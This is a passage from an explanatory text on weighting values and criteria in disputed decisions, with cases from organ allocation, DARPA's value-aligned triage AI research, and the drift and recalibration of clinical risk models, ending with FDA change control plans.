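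Equal weights can favor one concern when criteria overlap. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, so counting them separately gave about two-thirds of the weight to avoiding harm. Suppose a powerful bullet scores 80 for stopping effectiveness and 40 on each of the two harm criteria, where a higher score means less harm, while a safer bullet scores 50, 60 and 60. With three equally weighted criteria, the safer bullet wins by 56.7 to 53.3. If the policymakers had treated harm as one criterion and kept the weights equal, the powerful bullet would have won by 60 to 55.

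The choice of scale can also change which option wins. Suppose the powerful bullet is 10 percentage points more likely to stop an attacker, and the safer one is 8 percentage points less likely to cause harm. The candidates span 20 percentage points on each criterion, and scores run from 0 for the worst candidate to 100 for the best. The powerful bullet then scores 50 higher on stopping and 40 lower on safety, so it wins. If someone adds a feeble bullet that stretches the stopping range to 50 percentage points, the powerful bullet's lead on stopping shrinks to 20 and the safer bullet wins, even though nobody would buy the feeble one. The parties should therefore agree on the criteria and the ends of each scale before they see any ratings.

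### Checking whether the dispute affects the choice

Suppose a transplant committee must choose one of three policies for allocating organs. Each policy has two scores out of 100. The urgency score measures how well it serves patients who would soon die without a transplant, and the survival score measures how long recipients live afterwards. One group on the committee wants weights of 0.8 on urgency and 0.2 on survival, and the other wants the reverse. A group's regret for a policy is the gap between its weighted score for that policy and its weighted score for its favourite.

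| Policy | Urgency | Survival | Urgency group's score | Survival group's score | Urgency group's regret | Survival group's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 76 | 34 | 0 | 42 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 34 | 76 | 42 | 0 |

The committee can start by removing dominated policies. A policy that scored 50 on both criteria would be worse than B on each, so neither group could prefer it to B. None of the three policies in the table is dominated.

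Next, the committee can work out which policies score highest under at least one of the disputed weightings. If *w* is the weight on urgency, A scores 20 + 70*w*, B scores 60 and C scores 90 − 70*w*. C is best when *w* is below 0.43, A is best when it is above 0.57, and B is best in between. Each policy is best for some *w* between 0.2 and 0.8, so this dispute affects the choice.

If discussion narrowed the range to 0.6–0.8, option A would win at every weight in it, and the groups could stop arguing about the exact number. A decision support system can help by showing which options remain and the weight at which the preferred option changes.

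### Maximin and minimax regret

When several options remain, the committee needs a rule for choosing among them. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores here are 34 for A, 60 for B and 34 for C, so under maximin the committee would choose B.

The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose a fourth policy, E, scores 52 for urgency and 87 for survival. The urgency group gives it 59 and the survival group gives it 80. Maximin still picks B, because B's lowest score is 60 and E's is 59, even though switching to E would lower one group's score by one point and raise the other's by 20. A defender can reply that a guaranteed minimum is reasonable when nobody knows how to weigh one group's points against another's. But maximin also requires comparing the groups' scores, so a group that scored every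 policy very low would decide the outcome alone.

Minimax regret avoids that problem by measuring each group's regret, which is how far an option scores below that group's favourite. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regret is 16 for B and 42 for both A and C, so it picks B. If the committee adds E, the survival group's best score rises to 80. The largest regret is then 20 for B and 17 for E, so it picks E.

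Adding an option can change which policy this rule selects, even when it does not select the new one. Suppose a member proposes policy F, which scores 100 for urgency and 5 for survival. The urgency group gives F 81 points, so the group's regret for every other policy rises by 5. The largest regrets become 21 for B, 22 for E and 56 for F, and the choice switches from E back to B. Someone could propose an extreme policy just to cause such a switch. Supporters of the rule reply that what a group gives up depends on what was available. A committee can limit manipulation by closing the list of options before anyone calculates the scores.

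The regrets must also be in comparable units. If the urgency group persuaded everyone that each of its points mattered three times as much, its regret for B would be 48. Among the original three policies, A would then win, with a largest regret of 42. The convention of using the same 0-to-100 scales and making each group's weights add up to 1 rules out that claim without showing that it is wrong.

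### Theories of moral uncertainty

Philosophers have studied a related problem in which one person is unsure which moral view is right. Their theories use the probability that the person assigns to each view. A committee can use the same mathematics by replacing these probabilities with each group's share of influence, although somebody has to set those shares. Suppose the urgency group has 55% and the survival group has 45%.

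The simplest approach, called "my favourite theory", is to follow the most probable view, which selects A. It doesn't require comparing the two groups' scores. But it ignores how much the choice matters under the other view, and its result depends on how views are counted. If the urgency group split into two factions with 27.5% each, the survival group's 45% would become the largest share and the choice would change to C. One reply is to treat views as the same if they recommend the same action in the current case.

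Another method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging each option's scores using the shares as probabilities. A gets 0.55 × 76 + 0.45 × 34 = 57.1, B gets 60 and C gets 52.9, so B wins. This method does account for the stakes, but a view with enormous stakes can determine the result even if its share is small. If someone gave a 1% share to a view on which C was worth 10,000 points more than the others, that view alone would add about 100 points to C's average. A common response is to rescale every view so that its scores have the same spread. That stops anyone winning by inflating the scores, but it also reduces the influence of a view that really does imply higher stakes.

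A voting method needs only rankings, so it can include views that don't come with the scores needed for averaging. In a Borda count with three options, each view's first choice gets 2 points, its second gets 1 and its last gets none. With the 55:45 split, A gets 1.1, B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.9. The count ignores that the survival group dislikes A much more than B. Adding a near-duplicate option can also change the winner. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of B, which both groups rank just behind B, the totals become 2.0 for B and 1.65 for A, and B wins.

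The parliamentary model imagines delegates for each view who bargain over policy. One way to calculate the outcome is to multiply the groups' gains over what they would get if talks failed, and choose the policy with the largest product. If failure would leave each group with 34 points, policy B gives a product of 26 × 26 = 676, while policies A and C give zero because one group gains nothing. The result depends heavily on the fallback. If policy A stays in force when talks fail, the urgency group already has 76 points and no reason to compromise. Supporters of the model can reply that real negotiations work this way too, and that an authority can announce a fairer fallback before talks begin.

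| Procedure | Choice with a 55:45 split | Choice with a 65:35 split |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | B | B |
| Minimax regret | B | B |
| Most probable view | A | A |
| Expected choiceworthiness | B | A |
| Borda count | A | A |
| Bargaining from an equal fallback | B | B |

The procedures give different results, so choosing one is also a value judgment. The parties may still find it easier to agree on a procedure than on weights, especially if they choose it before they know which option it will select. For a one-off choice between two groups of equal standing, minimax regret has the advantage that each group can compare what it gives up with what the other gives up.

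### What happens when a system learns from pooled judgments

A builder might try to avoid the argument by collecting judgments from everyone and fitting the weights to them. Suppose the fitted weight is the average of the weights in the pool, and a share *s* of the judgments comes from the urgency group. The learned weight on urgency is

*w* = 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.6*s*

The system recommends policy A when *w* exceeds 4/7, which happens when *s* exceeds about 62%, and policy C when *s* falls below about 38%. If the urgency group supplies 62 of 100 judgments instead of 61, the recommendation changes from B to A.

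Expected choiceworthiness switches to A at the same 62% threshold. Averaging pooled judgments amounts to applying that theory, with each group's share of the data as the probability that the group is right. But a group's share may depend on who was on shift or had time to fill in forms, which is no reason to think the group's values are better. More judgments in the same proportions would only make the system more certain of the same average. If the staff changed and someone retrained the model, the policy could change without anyone deciding that it should.

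Learning from choices gives a different result. If each judge names a favourite policy and the system imitates the most common answer, it picks A once the urgency group supplies more than half the data. It never picks B, because no judge names B as their favourite.

The builder can give each group equal influence, regardless of how many judgments it supplied. In the example, this sets *w* to 0.5 and selects B. But someone still has to decide what counts as a group, since splitting one group into two would double its influence. It is safer to estimate each group's weights separately and show the range to whoever has authority to choose.

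### How the US transplant network weighted its lung score

The US organ transplant network faced these problems when it replaced its rules for allocating lungs. The old rules sorted patients into 36 classes, then ranked them within each class. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with the same blood type as the donor came ahead of a far sicker patient 251 nautical miles away with a compatible blood type. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) sets out the replacement, a single score out of 100. Each factor is rated from 0 to 1, and its weight is the most points it can contribute.

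The network's lung committee first wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. Analysts used revealed preference analysis, fitting a points score to records of how those rules had ranked patients. According to *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, the fitted weights are mainly useful for comparison with the weights people think the policy should have.

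The committee then asked the public to compare pairs of goals. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people did so, using a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The analytic hierarchy process, a standard method for such comparisons, turned their answers into weights. For example, if someone considers urgency and survival equally important, and each three times as important as short travel, the weights have a ratio of 3:3:1, or 43%, 43% and 14%.

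| Factor | Implied by old rules | Public exercise, groups counted equally | Final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival on the waiting list) | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Biology that makes a match harder | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Having been a living donor | – | 11% | 5% |
| Short distance and easy travel | 81% | 10% | 10% |

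A system trained to imitate past allocations would have kept distance as the dominant factor, although the public ranked it last. Weights also depend on the scales used. According to Alcorn, the 81% figure came from comparing a patient 0 miles from the donor with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which might be too far for a lung to travel. With more realistic distances, the weight on distance was far below 81%, though still the largest.

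Staff of transplant hospitals made up 44% of the participants and patients 31%, so the raw average leaned towards the hospital staff. A pool of training data has the same weakness. Alcorn therefore also reported results that counted six groups equally, and warned the committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion survey. The groups differed a good deal, and only hospital staff ranked urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, ranked priority for former living donors first, while every other group put it last or second to last.

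People also disagreed about how to balance urgency and survival. The old formula gave urgency 67% of their combined weight and survival 33%. Hospital staff wanted 56% for urgency and 44% for survival, while the general public wanted 36% and 64%. When members of the lung committee did the exercise, they gave urgency 27% of the whole score and survival 10%. Miller and Alcorn told the network's board that the community wanted about a quarter of the score for each, but the figures were 18% for urgency and 19% for survival when the groups were counted equally.

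Simulations then estimated the effects of different weights. Of the six policies in the second round, the one that gave 25% each to urgency and survival had the highest combined survival before and after transplant. A weight above 10% on blood type risked overcompensating and giving patients with types A and AB fewer transplants than those with O and B. Raising the weight on being under 18 above 20% made little difference to how many children received a transplant. These results narrowed the range of weights that people still had to argue about.

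The committee also asked how much sicker an adult would have to be to rank above a child. Under the final weights, a child gets 20 points for age, so an otherwise identical adult needs more than 20 extra points for urgency, out of a possible 25, to rank higher. People may find that comparison easier to judge than a weight of 20%.

Some commenters still objected during the public consultation in 2021:

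- Some wanted survival after transplant to count for less than urgency, because it is harder to predict. The committee kept them equal.
- Others wanted height and immune sensitisation, which rules out many donors, to count for more than blood type. The committee had little data on sensitisation and gave each of the three 5%.
- Some wanted more than 5% for former living donors, and the public exercise had favoured about 12%. The committee replied that such patients very rarely need a lung, and that the extra points would have to come from another factor.
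- One comment asked for more weight on travel costs than on other effects of distance. The committee said it would consider this once it had data from the new system.

The committee also kept an exception process for patients whom the score fits badly. A hospital can ask for extra points towards a particular goal, and nine reviewers from other hospitals vote on the request. Under the old system, hospitals had appealed 60 refusals since 2005 and won 24.

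*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* dates the new score's approval for clinical use to March 2023. The argument over travel later returned. In a letter signed by patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) opposed moving points from blood type and short stature to travel efficiency. It cited modelling that showed the change would increase deaths on the waiting list, particularly among the patients who are hardest to match. The policy was partly a response to concern that organs were going to patients out of sequence, but the Foundation maintained that this problem had largely resolved itself.

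HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, had reviewed the same practice. Its *A Year in Review* reports that the agency ordered a pause in related work on allocation scores until the network had corrected the problem. In 2026 HRSA announced that changes to the lung score had taken effect after the network's board took emergency action. The consultation had produced weights the network could use, but it hadn't ended the disagreement. Because the weights were public, patient groups could object to a specific transfer of points and ask for the evidence behind it.

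### Matching a system to one decision-maker

Another response to disagreement is to leave it unresolved and match the system to a particular person's values. In the Moment, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, takes this approach to triage, the sorting of casualties by priority. DARPA (2025) says the programme focuses on difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not on tasks with a clear right answer. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues explain that designers usually align decision support with ground truth or a consensus of trusted experts, but that this works poorly when experts decide in different styles. DARPA assigned separate teams to measure people's attributes, build software that matches them, and evaluate the results (DARPA, 2023).

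Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios to test six attributes:

| Attribute | A person high in it tends to | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | follow the rules even when that wastes time or effort | 3 |
| Fairness | ignore group membership, identity and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | prefer a narrower range of outcomes, even at a lower expected value | 8 |
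| Continuing care | stay with current patients rather than switch to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | favour patients who behaved well or did not cause their own injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | try to save the most people, even by withholding care from some | 21 |

The researchers described the attribute to language models and asked for a decision at either a high or a low level of it. They also tried a voting method that collects five answers under the target instruction and five under the opposite one, then subtracts each option's votes in the second set from its votes in the first. Suppose a model instructed to be highly fair picks patient X three times and patient Y twice, and under the opposite instruction picks X four times and Y once. X scores −1 and Y scores +1, so the system chooses Y. The subtraction removes a general preference for X unrelated to fairness.

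Without instructions, Llama 2 13B matched the labelled answer 49% of the time for high targets and 51% for low ones. Instructions alone raised these figures to 80% and 76%, and the voting method raised them to 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B stayed near 50% even with voting, so instructions gave almost no control over it. Utilitarianism and risk aversion were harder to control than protocol focus and continuing care.

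These figures show whether a model can follow a described value, but not whether it would make the same choices as a real medic with that value, because the people who wrote the scenarios also assigned the labels and designed them to be obvious. Some attributes also had very few scenarios.

In *ALIGN*, a team from the same company (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same scenarios. Average accuracy was 75.0% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, 65.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 75.3% for Qwen2.5 32B and 74.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, so larger models were not reliably easier to steer. Some models also failed on single attributes. For risk aversion, Qwen reached 87.5% but Llama 3.1 8B only 50%, no better than a model that ignored the target. Kaleido-XXL, which was built to represent different human values, had the highest average at 82.6% but scored only 50% on fairness.

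In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and, less severely, a person who tried to stop the thief. Without a target, the Mistral model treated the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. With a target of high moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

A choice between "high" and "low" is too coarse for most people, so *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) sets up tests in which users can ask for different trade-offs between values. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method used by one of the programme's contractors. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic finds the option whose rating is closest to the target. If the target for moral desert is 0.5 and the model rates the options 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the system picks the option rated 0.6. The ratings are learned,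 but anyone can see and edit the target.

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, tested intermediate values. They invented three people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, and asked each system to choose insurance plans for them. One system used case-based reasoning and learned from 5,000 examples. It estimated the risk tolerance implied by each possible choice by comparing it with similar past choices, then picked the choice whose risk tolerance was closest to that person's. The other systems, GPT-4 and GPT-5, received descriptions of the three people and used the voting method from the triage study.

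On 1,000 test questions, each asked for all three people, the case-based system and GPT-4 both scored 89.2% overall and GPT-5 scored 89.5%, a difference of about 9 answers in 3,000. Both language models were nearly perfect at the two extremes but did worse at 0.5, where the case-based system did better. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing words from the extremes, whereas the case-based system can take any number as its target.

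The result may not carry over to triage, because the people were artificial and a neural network had estimated the risk tolerance that went with each plan. It is still a reason for caution when rules are disputed, since a compromise between two parties will often lie near the middle of the scale.

### Trust in a system that shares one's values

In the Moment also tests whether people are more willing to hand decisions to a system that decides as they would. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The attributes studied were how much weight the staff gave to a patient's moral responsibility, belonging to the same unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties instead of treating the current ones.

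Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only .22 to .23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose, they preferred the aligned system to the untuned one 85% of the time. This matches Kitware's stated target for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025. Kitware says this phase aims at delegation without a human in the loop, which goes beyond decision support.

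Britain ran similar trials in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, medics reviewed the decisions of an unseen "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. The researchers told them only afterwards that it was AI, so opinions about AI couldn't affect the answers. But a medic's willingness to delegate doesn't show that the decisions are good for patients, because people may prefer decisions that repeat their own mistakes.

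### Who chooses the target

Steering a system to one person's values shifts the dispute to whose values to use. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that someone has to decide which attributes a user may steer, and that this decision can be subjective or arbitrary. The methods can also target either low or high levels of an attribute. For example, *DecisionFlow* (2025), which uses the same six triage attributes, includes both low and high fairness among its targets.

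Some targets may be unacceptable no matter who asks for them. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A system set to favour a medic's own unit could break that rule, even if it matched the medic perfectly and the medic trusted it. Whoever runs the system should therefore remove forbidden targets before anyone measures alignment.

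There is a case for letting the medic on duty choose among the permitted targets. The medic is responsible for the decision and already makes it by personal judgment, and the settings at least record that judgment. But the patients have no say. Medics in the trust studies were asked whether they would delegate, whereas almost a third of the participants in the lung exercise were patients.

Letting each person on duty choose the weights can also leave everyone worse off by their own standards. Suppose the urgency group and the survival group from the earlier example take turns, so that policies A and C each apply half the time. Each group would give this arrangement an average score of (76 + 34)/2 = 55, while both would give policy B 60. If B had scored only 50 on each criterion, taking turns would have been better for both groups, though patients with the same condition would still receive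 different treatment on different days.

An institution could instead set a permitted range and let individuals choose within it. In the example, any urgency weight from 0.43 to 0.57 leads to policy B, so staff could choose different weights in that range without changing anyone's treatment. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 would also allow policies A and C, and the institution would have to decide whether to accept treatment that differs between shifts. The institution should test the system at several settings inside the range, since the language models in the insurance study did well at the extremes and worst in the middle.

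## Updating a system when conditions drift

Even after an institution settles its value weights, drift can leave its predictive weights out of date. In the Australian study of emergency visits, regular retraining reduced the error in bed forecasts by roughly 40%. But retraining is the most drastic response to drift, and it can introduce new errors.

### Four responses to drift

| Response | What changes | Data needed | How it can go wrong |
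|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Nothing | Recent predictions and outcomes, to check accuracy | Errors grow unnoticed |
| Recalibrate | The conversion of scores into probabilities | Enough outcomes to estimate one or two numbers | Patients ranked in the wrong order stay that way |
| Refit | The weight on each existing factor | Many recent cases per factor | Chance patterns replace sound old weights |
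| Retrain | The whole model, perhaps with new inputs | As much as for a new model, plus a separate test set | The model learns temporary conditions, or the effects of its own warnings |

The amount of data needed for an update depends on how many numbers the builder has to estimate. Correcting the average prediction takes only one, the complication rate. If that rate is 5%, estimating it to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,800 cases, of which about 90 will have the complication. Under Dawes's rule of up to 20 cases per factor, refitting ten weights would take up to 200 cases, but only about 10 of those patients would have the complication. When an outcome is rare, the number of patients who have it is a better guide to whether there is enough data than the total number of patients.

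A builder with limited data can keep the refitted weights close to the old ones by minimising

prediction error on recent cases + λ × (sum of squared differences between new and old weights)

This works like Lichtenberg and Şimşek's penalty, except that it pulls the weights towards their old values and not towards each other.

### Recalibrating after the base rate falls

Suppose a model learned from patients of whom 10% had a complication, and the rate has since fallen to 5%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The simplest correction multiplies every patient's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

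(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.47

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 0.47 gives 0.118, which converts back to a risk of 0.118/1.118, or about 10.6%. The same correction turns 10% into 5% and 40% into 24%.

If the clinic treats patients whose risk is above 10%, it should now treat only those whose risk under the old model is above 19%. It could make the same decisions by keeping the old model and raising the threshold to 19%. But the threshold would then no longer match the cost ratio, and anyone who later changed the ratio would calculate the wrong threshold.

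The correction is exact if the mix of characteristics is unchanged both among patients with complications and among those without, and only the proportions of the two groups have changed. Otherwise it is an approximation. If better surgery has instead cut every patient's odds by the same factor, the right factor depends on how widely the risks vary. When half the patients started at 2% and half at 18%, multiplying each patient's odds by 0.47 lowers the average risk to 5.2%, which is close to the observed rate. When 90% started at 2% and the rest at 82%, the average falls only to 7.7%. A builder with individual records can search for the factor that makes the average prediction match the observed rate.

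The correction does harm if the rate fell only because healthier patients started arriving. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% still has a 20% risk, and the average prediction has already fallen to 5% without the correction. The builder should therefore compare the observed rate with the average prediction for the same patients, not with the rate in the old data.

Some models give high predictions that are too high and low predictions that are too low. The builder can then estimate a slope as well:

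log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(old odds)

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, a prediction of 80% becomes 67% and one of 20% becomes 33%. Recalibration keeps patients ranked in the same order as long as *b* is positive, so it can't help a model that has become worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### A Scottish model that kept its accuracy

Since 2006, Scotland's health service has used a score called SPARRA to predict who will need an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes its fourth version, built from the records of about 4.8 million residents. To see how such a model would age, the researchers trained one as of May 2014 and left it unchanged. They used it to predict admissions and deaths over the year following each of five dates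 from May 2015 to May 2017, with up-to-date patient records each time. Discrimination showed no statistically significant decline at any date, though samples this large should have made even a small decline visible.

The patients' data had to stay current, however. When the researchers kept each person's 2014 score and compared it with later admissions, discrimination and calibration gradually got worse. The loss of discrimination was larger than the difference between versions 3 and 4 of SPARRA. That difference was important in practice, because version 4's 50,000 highest-ranked people included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than version 3's did. Very high risk tended to be temporary, so a list of high-risk patients was soon out of date even though the weights were still usable.

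Version 3 provides a longer test because its weights had not changed since 2012. For predictions made in 2016 and 2017, its discrimination was .781, compared with .788 for a newly fitted linear model with more inputs and .799 for the full version 4. After four or five years, the old weights had apparently lost little of their discrimination. All of these results predate COVID-19, and Liley and colleagues say the effects of the pandemic still need checking.

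Retraining also poses practical problems. Privacy rules prevented the team from taking the trained version 4 out of the secure system where they had built it. Developers had to rebuild the data processing elsewhere, check that every input matched, and train the model again. They could not reproduce the original exactly because the software and the way they split the data differed, so they had to compare the two models' accuracy before using the new one.

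### Heart surgery models that drifted

Risk models for heart surgery in the UK kept their accuracy less well. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied 227,087 adult patients, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016, then tested them and EuroSCORE II, an established European risk score, on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. All six declined on a measure that combined discrimination, calibration, usefulness for decisions and two other measures of accuracy.

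The table shows discrimination for four of the models at the start and end of the test period, calculated from straight lines the researchers fitted to the monthly results. A random forest averages many decision trees. eCART uses boosted trees.

| Model | January 2017 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | .843 | .825 |
| Random forest | .839 | .829 |
| Logistic regression | .831 | .807 |
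| Neural network | .831 | .795 |

Calibration changed much less. The neural network's average calibration error grew by about 0.1 percentage points, and logistic regression showed no significant change. Recalibrating these models would therefore have helped little, because they mainly got worse at ranking patients. The study did not test whether refitting would have helped, and it might not have if the later patients were simply harder to tell apart.

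The study's results conflict on which model drifted most. EuroSCORE II's combined score had the steepest decline in the trend across all months, but the smallest drop (.014) between the first three months of 2017 and the same months of 2019. Boosted trees had the largest drop (.029) between those periods but still had the highest combined score in both, so the model that loses most may remain the best one available. Some of the significance tests treated 1,000 random resamplings of the same patients as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

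Performance fell at about the same times as the mix of planned, urgent and emergency operations changed sharply, in late 2017 and mid-2018. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the change in mix caused the falls. Heart surgery covers a narrow range of patients, so a change in who has an operation may affect its models more than a similar change would affect a score covering most of Scotland. The two may therefore need different retraining schedules.

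### Recalibration and fairness in veterans' surgery

Some organisations update on a schedule. The American College of Surgeons, for example, retrains its model for comparing hospitals twice a year. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, instead updated models only when monitoring showed a need. They used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities from 2013 to 2023. They trained three random forests on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured their performance every quarter from 2014. One copy of each model stayed unchanged, and the other went through this procedure:

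1. Keep a running curve that relates predicted risk to recent outcomes.
2. Raise an alert if the gap between the predictions and the curve grows.
3. Select the recent cases that reflect current performance.
4. Use those cases to compare four options: no change, a shift in the odds, a shift and a slope, or a flexible curve.
5. Prefer the smallest change that improves the predictions.

Every update was therefore a recalibration. Over ten years, the procedure updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The pneumonia and readmission models each needed two updates in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the usual outcome rates. A correction fitted to a few unusual months may soon need replacing.

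Without updates, accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) and calibration worsened in all three models. Updating kept calibration steady for death and pneumonia but did not restore accuracy. For readmission, it restored both, although sensitivity fell below its starting level. The readmission rate had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3%, so the unchanged model probably overestimated risk and flagged more patients. This would catch more readmissions but also raise more false alarms. Recalibration can lower sensitivity and still reduce expected loss if the threshold reflects the actual consequences of each type of error. The researchers chose their thresholds to maximise the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the results don't show which version would have led to better decisions.

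The effects on fairness were mixed. Davis and colleagues measured fairness as the gap in performance between women and men, and between Black and White patients. Race was not an input to the models.

| Gap in performance | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for readmission, women and men | Grew | Returned close to its original size |
| Accuracy for death, women and men | Grew | Grew less |
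| Accuracy for pneumonia, women and men | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Accuracy for pneumonia, Black and White patients | Grew | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Calibration for pneumonia, women and men | Shrank | Stayed about the same |

The calibration gap in the last row shrank without updates because the predictions for men got worse. Updating the model improved those predictions and restored the gap. A hospital that looked only at the gap would prefer the unchanged model, although it was less accurate for men and no better for women. The hospital should report the model's performance for each group as well as the gap.

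A single correction can also harm a small group. Suppose a model predicts 10% for 900 men and 100 women, and the men's risk has fallen to 5% while the women's is still 10%. The 1,000 patients will have about 55 events, so recalibration lowers every prediction to 5.5%. That is nearly right for the men but little more than half the women's true risk, which the old model had predicted correctly. Separate corrections would solve this, but 100 women would have only about 10 events, too few for a reliable estimate. In the veterans' data, only 9% of operations were on women.

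Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, though they made many and used a stricter significance level than usual. The results are good evidence that updates can affect groups differently, but weaker evidence about which groups would gain or lose in other settings.

### When a warning prevents the outcome

Recalibration, refitting and retraining all treat recorded outcomes as evidence of how much risk patients face. If staff respond to a warning and prevent the outcome, the records understate the risk the patient would have faced without their help. A model retrained on those records can learn that a warning sign is harmless.

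Liley and colleagues faced this problem with SPARRA. GPs could already see version 3's scores when the records for training version 4 were collected. A GP who saw a high score might have arranged closer follow-up and prevented an admission. Version 3 had estimated the risk under ordinary care, while version 4 estimated the risk after GPs had responded to version 3. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, some patients' scores would fall, and those patients might lose the care that had kept them out of hospital.

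A simple simulation shows how the error can repeat. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a certain warning sign. Without extra care, 30% of them need an emergency admission, and extra care halves that to 15%. GPs give extra care whenever the model's risk score is above 20%, and the health service retrains the model every year on the previous year's records.

| Year | Predicted risk | Extra care | Admissions |
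|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| 4 | 15% | No | 300 |

Retraining leads to 900 admissions over the four years, compared with 600 if the health service had left the model alone. Recalibration would cause the same problem. In the first year, a monitoring system would find 150 admissions where the model had predicted 300, and would report drift. The problem would arise even if GPs gave extra care to only 70% of these patients, because the observed rate would be 19.5%, still below the threshold.

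Liley and colleagues propose giving GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. Ideally, GPs would act on version 3 first and then on version 4, but the researchers consider that impractical. In their tests, using the higher score slightly reduced discrimination and calibration. In the simulation, it would keep the score at 30% and the extra care in place. But the score can't fall even when the underlying risk does. If a new drug cut these patients' risk to 10% without extra care, GPs would still see 30%.

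Another remedy is to record who received extra care and estimate what their risk would have been without it. This works only if some similar patients did not receive that care. If GPs helped everyone above the threshold, the records would contain no such patients. The same problem arises when a hospital tries to learn from a fixed rule. If GPs chose which patients to help, they may have chosen the sickest, and the comparison would be misleading.

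A health service could also withhold the score for a small random group. Withholding it for 100 of the 1,000 patients would lead to about 30 admissions, enough to estimate the true risk to within about 9 percentage points, but about 15 of those admissions would have been preventable. Someone would have to decide whether a safer update for future patients justified that harm. A smaller group would reduce the harm but give a less certain estimate.

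### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a company that sells a model as a medical device must normally submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get permission before making a significant change to the model. Under a law passed in December 2022, the company can instead ask the FDA to authorise specific future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the company will make and test it, and assess its benefits and risks.

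The guidance describes three types of change that may be suitable:

- retraining on new data from the same kinds of patients and signals to improve performance
- accepting the same signal from new equipment, or adding a limited number of new inputs
- adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients for whom there was previously too little data

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. A change listed in the plan needs no further review if the company makes it by the agreed method and meets the agreed performance targets. A plan can cover models that update themselves, and it can allow different versions at different hospitals.

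In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the plan lets the manufacturer of an intensive care alarm retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin 2 percentage points, no version could fall below 88%. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, three updates could lower sensitivity to 84%.

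In the same example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the original could not. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise that ability. In another example, a company retrains software for ventilator settings as planned but has to check it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. That also requires a new application.

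In the webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explain that plans are optional and that a company must submit a new application to add one to a device already on sale. One participant asked whether a plan could let a device without AI start retraining with AI methods. The staff said it might, but one warned that the studies supporting the original software might not suit an AI model. A plan is therefore easier to use for updating learned weights than for replacing fixed ones.

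The FDA reissued its guidance on predetermined change control plans in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, say it covers what a plan must include and when a change still requires a new application. The FDA's web page for the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists that version as final and describes the same three parts.

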